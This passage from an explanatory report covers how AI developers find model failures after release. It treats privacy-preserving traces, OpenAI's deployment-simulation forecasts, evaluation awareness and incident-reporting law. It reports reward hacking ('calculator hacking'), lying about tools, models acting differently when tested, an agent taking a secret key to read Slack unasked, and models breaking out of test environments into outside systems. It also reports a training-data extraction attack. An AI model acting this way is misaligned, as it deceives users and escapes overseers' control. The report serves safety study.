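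Even with names removed, an attacker who knew how many records each customer had could identify the customer in 97 of the 240 runs, whichever version was shared. When the researchers removed seven counts from the version with comparison facts, this attack identified no one, and the program still handled all 210 faults. In one of the three workflows, pseudonyms also made it easier to tell that two traces concerned the same customer.

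### Would this work outside the laboratory?

All three workflows were synthetic, with invented customers and planted faults, and the list of permitted repairs was short. Xu and colleagues also chose the comparison facts with the planted kinds of fault in mind, which gave their diagnostic program an advantage. They tried to correct for this with a second, independently written program. It produced the right output in all 42 faulty runs with pseudonyms, in 39 with comparison facts and in 28 with ordinary redaction.

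In two of the three failures with comparison facts, the shared facts left out a file setting that the program needed. In the third, a true but irrelevant fact about payment totals left the program with two equally good repairs, so it chose neither. Whoever prepares a trace has to guess what the recipient will need, which is hardest when the kind of failure is new.

The pattern was similar in a further test in which a small language model ran the workflows. The original program detected all 36 cases of wrong or mixed customers with comparison facts and none with ordinary redaction. But comparison facts are of little use to a diagnostic tool that can't interpret them. When another model tried to name the fault in each run, it was right in only 30 of 144 cases with comparison facts, compared with 26 with technical measurements alone.

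The pharmacy could use the same idea. Its software could report that the customer's message contained an age and that the translated search query did not. That would lead an engineer to the translation step without revealing the mother's words, her name or the child's age. Replacing the age with a pseudonym would also show where the age disappeared, but the engineer couldn't tell that the patient was a child, and so couldn't judge the dose. But free text is harder to handle than a table of customer records. Someone at the chain would have to write the check for ages, and others for weights, allergies and pregnancies.

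### From a pattern to a cause

Summaries are most useful for deciding where to look. They could show the pharmacy's developer that many customers ask about children's doses and that some of these customers write in Zulu. If an analyst asks the right question, they could also show that replies in Zulu give adult doses unusually often. But the developer would still need a trace to tell whether the model or the translation step was at fault.

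Google's study of image conversations has the same limitation. Tucker-Ray and colleagues found that people who made images for social media threw away a result and started again about twice as often as they asked for a small change. Many may have been unhappy with the results, but no one can tell from the totals what was wrong with any image. Anthropic's engineers ran into this problem in 2025, when they needed the affected conversations to reproduce their bugs.

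A failure that happens only once or twice may never appear in a summary, because Clio drops small groups and Urania's noise hides them, both to protect the privacy of the people in them. The developer then depends on someone noticing the failure and sharing a trace that still contains the evidence.

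## Can past conversations predict a new model's failures before release?

Summaries and traces help developers understand failures that have already happened. A company replacing one model with another may have records of how people used the old one, which it can use to look for failures before the new model can hurt anyone. OpenAI has used such records to forecast how often a new model will misbehave.

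### How Deployment Simulation works

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with five steps. First, OpenAI takes a random sample of real conversations with the old model and cuts each one off after one of the user's messages. Second, the new model reads what remains and writes the next reply. If a mother had asked ChatGPT about fever medicine, the new model would get her question as she typed it, along with any earlier messages.

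Third, software searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before. Fourth, OpenAI finalises a list of failures, and a judge model counts the replies that contain each one. If 20 of 200,000 replies contain a failure, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. Fifth, after the release, the same judge labels real conversations with the new model, and OpenAI compares the real rates with the forecasts.

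Replaying past conversations with a new model resembles silent running, but it uses saved conversations rather than live ones, so a developer can finish it before the new model goes into use. It also takes less guesswork than writing tests by hand. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a developer can cover more situations by replaying more conversations, without writing a new test for each one.

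The fifth step makes the method easier to check than most safety tests before release, which don't predict a rate that could turn out to be wrong. However, the same judge produces both the forecast and the real rate. If it wrongly flags some kind of harmless reply, it will probably do so both times, and the forecast will look accurate. Many of the rates are around 10 per 100,000, low enough that false positives alone could account for them. OpenAI had validated its judges for earlier safety reports, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may be imperfect.

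### Whose conversations did OpenAI use?

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason in writing before they answer. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involved harmful content or conversation, such as help with violent crime or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search.

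To protect privacy, the researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Software removed identifying details first, and the paper gives only totals.

The forecasts excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the business interface, the coding agent Codex, employees' conversations, Temporary Chats, and conversations with attached files, which the software couldn't process. Developers often see these uses least, because of business contracts or users' wish for privacy. Those are good reasons not to replay such conversations, but leaving them out means the forecasts apply mainly to the ChatGPT traffic that OpenAI was already freest to study.

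Excluding the business interface also excludes most failures that can occur when another company builds a product on the model, such as the pharmacy chain's faulty translation. Including it would not have been enough to find a wrong dose, because none of the 20 categories covers unintentional errors. The category "fabricated facts", for example, applies only if the model's reasoning indicates that the information is untrue, so it would not cover an assistant that accurately copies an adult dose from the wrong leaflet.

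The chain could run a version of the method itself. Before switching to a new model, it could replay its last thirty days of conversations and have a pharmacist check a sample of the dosing answers against the approved leaflets. It would have to rerun the translation and the search as well as the model, because the saved conversations already contain the leaflets the old search found.

### Did the forecasts come true?

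Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. One was OpenAI's older test, Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the 11 categories of harmful content. The other was to assume that each failure would be as common with the new model as with the old one.

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, the rate of one of those nine kinds of content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the older test in seven. Three of the older test's six misses were about extremism. It had found no extremist replies from any of the models, so it predicted no change each time. Including small changes narrows the gap, with the simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and the older test in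 16.

Only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4, the one release for which the researchers finalized their forecasts before looking at the outcome. The simulation got all four right and the older test got two, which is encouraging but based on very few cases.

Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a failure with a real rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Assuming no change often works well too, because many rates change little from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than that assumption in only 11 of the 20 categories.

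The main test that the researchers had registered in advance used a score for each category. If the judge finds *K* failures in *N* real replies, and the forecast was that a share *p* would fail, then

score = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

A lower score is better, and mistakes about common failures raise the score more. Forecasting half the true rate adds about 100 times as much to the score for a failure that occurs 300 times per 100,000 replies as for one that occurs three times. On average, the simulation scored slightly worse than a forecast that assumed no change.

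The table shows the eight categories that affected this comparison most, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | Real rate for GPT-5.2, used as the no-change forecast | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | No change |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | No change |
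| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | No change |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Simulation |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | No change |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | No change |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Simulation |

The simulation's most successful prediction was that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2. A developer who assumed no change would have missed this increase. In the overall score, a poor forecast for fabricated facts cancelled out that success, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

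The researchers point out that the simulation beat the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favors the simulation, because it includes only categories in which assuming no change was wrong by at least that factor. A developer doesn't know before the release which categories those will be.

The results above also call for caution because they come from a second set of forecasts, registered after GPT-5.4 came out. The researchers registered the first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered the second set on April 20, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The first set did not significantly beat either alternative, and it was the only one that OpenAI could have used to decide whether to release the model.

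Williams and colleagues later found two errors of their own. In one, they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. With both errors corrected, the simulation still beat the older test on the registered score, by a margin that chance alone would produce about 5 percent of the time. They say this result should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

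### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for information. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. For example, if someone asks how many millilitres of a syrup contain a certain dose, the model might do the division in the browser and reply as if it had looked the answer up. The arithmetic may well be right, but the user might trust the answer too much because it seems to come from a source.

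Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later replayed GPT-5's old conversations using GPT-5.1, their automated search found the behaviour. This suggests that old conversations can bring out a failure that the old model never had. But the team already knew about calculator hacking, and it was fairly common, so this is limited evidence that the search would find a rare and unfamiliar failure.

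The search found no new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations, and the researchers conclude that none occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. A failure that common would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and they assume that the search detects anything that appears at least ten times. The discovery of calculator hacking only slightly supports that assumption.

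The simulation did much worse at predicting how common calculator hacking would be in GPT-5.4. It forecast a drop from 11 cases per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 1.7, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A developer who relied on the forecast would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, but it more than tripled. Williams and colleagues say errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

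### Where did the errors come from?

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If the simulated environment had been perfect, the replay would have reproduced the real failure rates, apart from chance. They then compared GPT-5.4's replies in its own conversations with its replies in GPT-5.2's conversations, which showed how much the choice of conversations mattered.

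The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software than customers used, and they have since corrected this. Anthropic had a related problem when its staff tested versions of Claude Code that its customers weren't using. The two kinds of error can also partly cancel, so an accurate forecast may be partly due to luck.

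The choice of conversations still matters, because rates often varied more from week to week with the same model than between successive models, although OpenAI's changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this. The researchers sampled from a long period and now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

By July 2026, OpenAI was using the method in its safety reports. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median environment error of only 1.2 on harmful content for a replay of GPT-5.5's own conversations. It forecasts that with Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, disallowed sexual content will rise by 40 percent and bad replies about mental health will fall by about the same proportion. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation too much. It said it would prioritize these checks in future.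 Until it does them, outsiders can't tell whether the improved simulation makes better forecasts.

### Evaluation awareness

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. This can make a test misleading even if the judge labels every reply correctly, because a model that behaves well only in tests will get a good score and then misbehave in use.

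Traditional tests are easy to recognise because they often contain exam-style questions or ask for a file called "solution.py". A real conversation has few such clues because its user wasn't writing a test. Williams and colleagues measured the difference with GPT-5.2. They used a separate copy of the model to judge whether each conversation was a test, and other copies to read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering.

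| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning mentions a test of the model's alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8%, in alignment tests |
| The reasoning discusses how the model is graded or monitored | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

Many of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests came from people informally trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The simulation was far closer to real use than any traditional test was on the first and third measures, and far closer than the alignment tests were on the second. The last two measures depend on what the model writes in its reasoning, so they would miss a model that recognised a test without mentioning it.

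### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, websites and other programs. A single coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls. OpenAI can't safely let an unreleased model repeat those calls on live systems to test it, because the model might delete data or leak secrets.

The researchers instead had another language model generate the tools' responses. To make these realistic, they gave it the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. A second model then compared each simulated run with the real one and picked which it judged to be real. It picked the simulated run 11.6 percent of the time when the simulating model had none of the extra information and 49.5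 percent when it had all of it, close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later test in which two models redid the last step of 54,218 internal tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one case, an employee had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from a running service's settings and used it to read messages on Slack, the workplace chat service, without asking permission. A test with only the employee's request, and no realistic files and services, would have contained no key for Astra to take.

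Evaluation awareness was a bigger problem here than in ordinary chats. Astra's reasoning showed it in 9.6 percent of simulated runs and Sol's in 2.8 percent, compared with 0.76 percent in the original work, which several models had done. The judge also mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6 percent of the time, less often than in the earlier test. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, so Astra might recognise tests more often than its written reasoning shows.

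Both sets of tasks came from OpenAI's employees, who are probably more skilled than most customers and work on different things. OpenAI describes the Astra results as evidence about risk inside the company rather than a direct measure of safety for outside users.

### Can outsiders use public conversations instead?

Regulators and independent researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, and users have good reason to want those conversations kept private. A possible substitute is WildChat, the public collection that Anthropic's research partners used to try out their questions. Its creators gathered about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their conversations published without their names.

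In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the resulting failure rates with those in real use. The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average. For the three models covered in the paper by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Replaying WildChat also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, although people had written the conversations more than a year before the model existed.

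An average error of a factor of three is small enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, but often too large to tell which of two similar models is safer. Forecasts based on WildChat were right about which of two models would have the lower rate of a failure 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some forecasts were much worse than the average. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95 percent of them fell between about 11 times too low and 11 times too high.

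Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of failure most closely connected with agents as for the other categories. These six include lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because that figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. It makes sense that WildChat would do badly here, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and 3 percent were a single greeting. People who agree to publish their conversations may also avoid sensitive subjects.

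Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because companies usually don't let them see a model's full chain of thought. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the judge, the average error for misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding it mattered most for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. Without the reasoning, it can be hard for a judge to tell whether the model was unsure of an answer it gave confidently.

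Outsiders can use a public dataset to compare different companies' models on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to check the responses for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents high-stakes test conversations, and the WildChat and Petri rankings of those models were almost identical. Ordinary conversations may therefore reveal something about how models behave when the stakes are high, though Sheahan and Carroll suggest the more cautious explanation that both methods mostly measure general quality. They also warn that GPT-5.4 may favour models from OpenAI, its own developer. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

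OpenAI could measure WildChat's errors only because it had private data to compare WildChat with. It is unclear whether the errors would be similar for other companies' models, especially since WildChat consists of people's conversations with older OpenAI models. Another company could find out by making the same comparison, and could publish the error rates without releasing any conversations.

### Rare failures and longer conversations

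OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure failures that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10 percent chance of including it. Replaying more conversations would help, but a developer may not have enough or may have promised to delete them.

Williams and colleagues suggest choosing more of the conversations in which a severe failure is likely, then correcting the estimate for that choice. For example, a developer could replay many more questions about medicines and give each one less weight in the total. This works only if the developer can guess which conversations are risky. Tests in which experts try to provoke a dangerous reply are still necessary, although they don't measure how often ordinary users would get one.

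Like silent running, the simulation can't show how a new model's reply would change what the user does next. Suppose the old model told a user that their neighbours probably weren't spying on them, and the user changed the subject. If a new model had agreed with the suspicion, the user might have kept talking about it and become more and more convinced. A replay of the saved conversation would include the new model's first bad reply, but the user's later messages would still be the ones they wrote to the old model.

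In early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the researchers' estimates. Comparing GPT-5.4's replies in its own conversations with its replies in GPT-5.2's also suggests that changes in users' behaviour had a limited effect on most rates. But these were successive models from one company, and a bigger change might affect users more. GPT-5.4 encouraged unhealthy emotional reliance in 32.1 of every 100,000 replies, three times the forecast of 10.6. Longer conversations may have contributed to the gap, since dependence can build up over many messages, but the simulated environment could also explain it.

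New abilities cause a similar problem because people give a new model work they would never have given the old one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Once employees began using it, the model failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole tasks, then restored access for some employees.

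## Who must collect or pass on evidence of failures?

OpenAI could turn its employees' bad experiences into new tests because it ran the model, kept the records and employed the users. When these roles are split between organisations, evidence moves between them only if someone chooses to send it or a law requires it. A law can give the developer new evidence by requiring deployers to tell it about failures or by requiring it to look for them itself. But many reporting laws only require the developer to tell an authority what it already knows, which doesn't help it detect failures it hasn't noticed.

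### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's most detailed duties concern high-risk systems. These include systems for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices.

Most of these duties do not yet apply in December 2026. The EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Systems for the listed uses that are on the market before the new date will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

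Article 12 of the Act requires a high-risk system to log events automatically. The developer and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, says otherwise. If these rules applied to the pharmacy chain, it would still have its records when a mother complained after six weeks. But the developer doesn't receive a log kept on the chain's server, and Article 12 does not generally require a log to include the full text of each question and answer.

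Article 26 helps the developer more, because it requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the developer's instructions and pass on relevant information. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the developer and the authorities and stop using the system. If it identifies a serious incident, it must tell the developer immediately, before anyone else. Because the developer writes the instructions, it can also influence the information it receives. It could, for example, tell a pharmacy to check a sample of dosing answers in every language.

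Article 72 requires the developer to have a plan for actively collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, so waiting for complaints would not be enough. However, the article refers to data that deployers "may" provide and doesn't give the developer a right to their records. A developer that wants a monthly sample of conversations still has to negotiate with the deployer for it.

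*Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to report serious incidents to the national authority. These are incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The developer must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

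Most of Article 73 concerns what the developer must tell others, but two of its rules could also bring the developer evidence. First, the 15-day reporting period can be read as starting when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, which gives the developer a strong reason to insist that deployers report incidents to it promptly. Second, the developer must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause before telling the authorities.

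The European Commission published draft guidance on these reports in September 2025. The Commission's *AI Act* (2025) lists early detection of risks among the aims of the reporting duty. But someone must first connect the harm to the system, which is often the hardest step when the failure is silent.

### A hospital's missed diagnosis

Suppose a private hospital in the EU buys a model that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The developer put the model on the market in 2029, after all the postponed duties began to apply. In March the hospital updates its scanner software, which slightly changes the images. On 1 April the model marks a scan as clear, the doctor on duty trusts it, and the patient suffers lasting brain damage. On 20 April a senior radiologist reviews the case and sees the bleed.

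The hospital still has logs of the model version and its output, and the scan is in the patient's medical record. Under Article 26, the hospital must inform the developer immediately. The developer could not have found the failure alone, because nothing crashed and it had no way to see the scan.

For most high-risk systems, the developer would have to report by 5 May if the deadline ran from the hospital's discovery. If the hospital waited until 4 May to call, the developer would have one day left. For medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of Article 73 limits reports under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental rights, and injuries to patients are reported under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. That regulation gives the developer, as the manufacturer, 15 days to report after finding out, or 10 for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health. A late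 call from the hospital therefore doesn't shorten the developer's deadline, but the regulator learns of the injury later. Because Article 73 is about reports to authorities, its limit doesn't seem to remove the hospital's own duty to inform the developer.

Next, the developer's engineers must reproduce the error. They need the scan and the scanner's settings, but a duty to inform the developer may not require the hospital to hand these over, and the GDPR limits how the hospital can share health data. If the hospital sends only a one-line summary, the engineers may be unable to reproduce the error, as in the pharmacy example. A scan with the patient's identity removed and the settings included would be much more useful to them.

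The monitoring plan becomes useful once the developer suspects the scanner update, because the developer can then ask other hospitals with the same scanner whether the model has been finding fewer bleeds since they installed the update.

If the same thing happened in December 2026, the Medical Device Regulation would apply but these AI Act duties would not. The manufacturer would have to report the injury once it knew about it, but the hospital's duty to report would depend largely on national law. Under either set of rules, a hospital that never compares the model's results with later diagnoses would have nothing to pass on.

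### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and these rules took effect before 2027. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrections "without undue delay", according to the text quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

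This duty has already had some effect. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. By November, the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, how these had affected the EU and what they had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

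The report to the AI Office told the regulator about something OpenAI already knew, and it would not have helped OpenAI find a failure in a customer's product. The Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that build on it, but it doesn't generally require those companies to send back evidence of failures. The code of practice partly makes up for this. It expects developers to look for incidents in news reports, research and incident databases, and to tell users and other companies how to report them.

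### California and New York

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

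California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The pharmacy's wrong doses would therefore almost certainly fall outside the law, even if they harmed several children. Members of the public can also report critical incidents to the state. Their reports could contain evidence the developer lacks, but the law doesn't require the state to share it with the developer.

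New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. According to Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Developers therefore don't have to report every rumour, but a developer that doesn't investigate may never make that determination. Amendments signed in March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki, brought the Act closer to California's law.

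The agreement behind the New York law recognises that developers often can't see what happens to their models. If another company has modified the model, the developer may describe the limits of its knowledge in its report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It would be unfair to punish a developer for facts it had no way to learn, but no one has to tell the developer what the other company saw.

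### Medical devices

The United States has required manufacturers to report medical device problems since 1984, so there is much more experience with this system than with any AI law. Manufacturers must generally report within 30 days of learning of a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either, or within five working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public. Hospitals must report deaths to the manufacturer and the regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 working days.

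The hospital's report can give the developer evidence it lacked. The manufacturer's duty can also produce new evidence, because the FDA treats anything a manufacturer could learn by contacting the hospital as information it should reasonably have. A manufacturer therefore can't just pass on a vague complaint without seeking more detail.

People often don't report failures. In 1986, the US General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) found that less than 1 percent of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Congress made reporting compulsory for hospitals in 1990, but when the FDA inspected 17 hospitals in 2016, some had failed to report deaths or serious injuries, and some lacked adequate reporting procedures. Nobody knows what share of AI device failures is reported now, because calculating it would require a count of the unreported ones.

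AI failures are probably even easier to miss. Staff can see when a pump breaks, but if a model misses a bleed, the harm may look like the natural course of the illness or a doctor's mistake. Hospitals also don't have to report malfunctions that injured no one, such as when a model misses a bleed but a radiologist catches it in time, though such reports would be very useful to a developer. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined FDA reports for about 950 AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023 and concluded that the existing system is not good enough to assess whether such devices are safe and effective.

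The FDA has begun to consider other methods. In September 2025 it asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a closer look. Regular measurement doesn't depend on a busy nurse recognising a failure and filling in a form, but it requires ground truth, which someone has to pay for.

The table applies the same test to each duty.

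| Duty | Who must act | Status in December 2026 | Does the developer get evidence it lacked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: keep logs of high-risk systems | Developer and deployer | Postponed | Only if it controls the logs or the deployer shares them |
| EU: monitor the system and inform the developer | Deployer | Postponed | Yes, if the deployer notices the failure |
| EU: monitoring plan | Developer | Postponed | Yes, if deployers cooperate |
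| EU: serious incidents with high-risk systems | Developer | Postponed | Perhaps, through the investigation |
| EU: serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models | Developer | In force | Little |
| California: critical safety incidents | Developer | In force | Little |
| New York: critical safety incidents | Developer | Starts 1 January 2027 | Little |
| US: deaths and serious injuries involving devices | Hospital | In force | Yes, if the hospital reports them |
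| US: deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving devices | Manufacturer | In force | Some, because it must seek missing details |

### Flaw reports and incident databases

Outsiders sometimes find failures that a developer missed despite having all the data. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. The model eventually stopped and began to print passages from its training data, some of which contained people's contact details. The researchers extracted more than 10,000 passages for about $200. They told OpenAI in August and waited 90 days before publishing *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. OpenAI could see its users' conversations, but few users would have had a reason to type such a request.

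An outside researcher's report is useful to a developer because it includes a prompt that reproduces the failure. It also exposes no user's conversation, since the researcher wrote the prompt. But researchers who probe a model can break its terms of use and lose their accounts, and they may worry that the company will sue. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, a standard form for flaw reports, and a way to send one report to every developer whose model may have the same flaw, since a prompt that makes one company's model fail often works on others.

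Public incident databases collect failures that have already been reported, mostly in the press. They are useful for learning what to look for. If a database had an entry about a translation step that dropped patients' ages, a second pharmacy could test for the same fault before launching its own assistant. The databases are much less useful for diagnosis, because a news story rarely includes the prompt, the model version or the trace. They also can't show how common a failure is, since a journalist is more likely to hear about a lawsuit than about a parent who noticed the error in time.

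### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An external reviewer can examine evidence that a company won't publish. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report that rated as low the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The report also contained unflattering facts about the company's safeguards. For example, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not cover contractors' chats for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

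Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the claim about misalignment for METR, the non-profit that also took part in the Clio studies. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

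Anthropic gave Jurkovic and colleagues its internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they worked only from that document. They couldn't draw their own sample of logs or test whether the monitors caught planted failures, so they couldn't establish how much the monitoring missed. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers say the changes they made in response to its comments were minor and didn't affect their conclusions.

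Anthropic has since offered much more access. According to the Japanese article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the company announced on 15 October that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team. Anthropic also gave up any veto over METR's publication of its risk analysis.

Giving a reviewer more access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to describe how much its findings depended on the missing evidence. Readers therefore know which findings they have to take on METR's word, which is better than not knowing that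 anything was removed.

The prospect of a review can also help a company find its own failures. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had given it access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using software to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no further incidents of similar or worse severity.

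Anthropic had held the record of the fourth incident for about seven months without knowing of the incident, so a law requiring it to report what it knew would not have made it report any sooner. The incident records came mostly from tests and training, so the company could search them without reading customers' messages. A similar search of production data would be much harder to justify.

### Cost, confidentiality and surveillance

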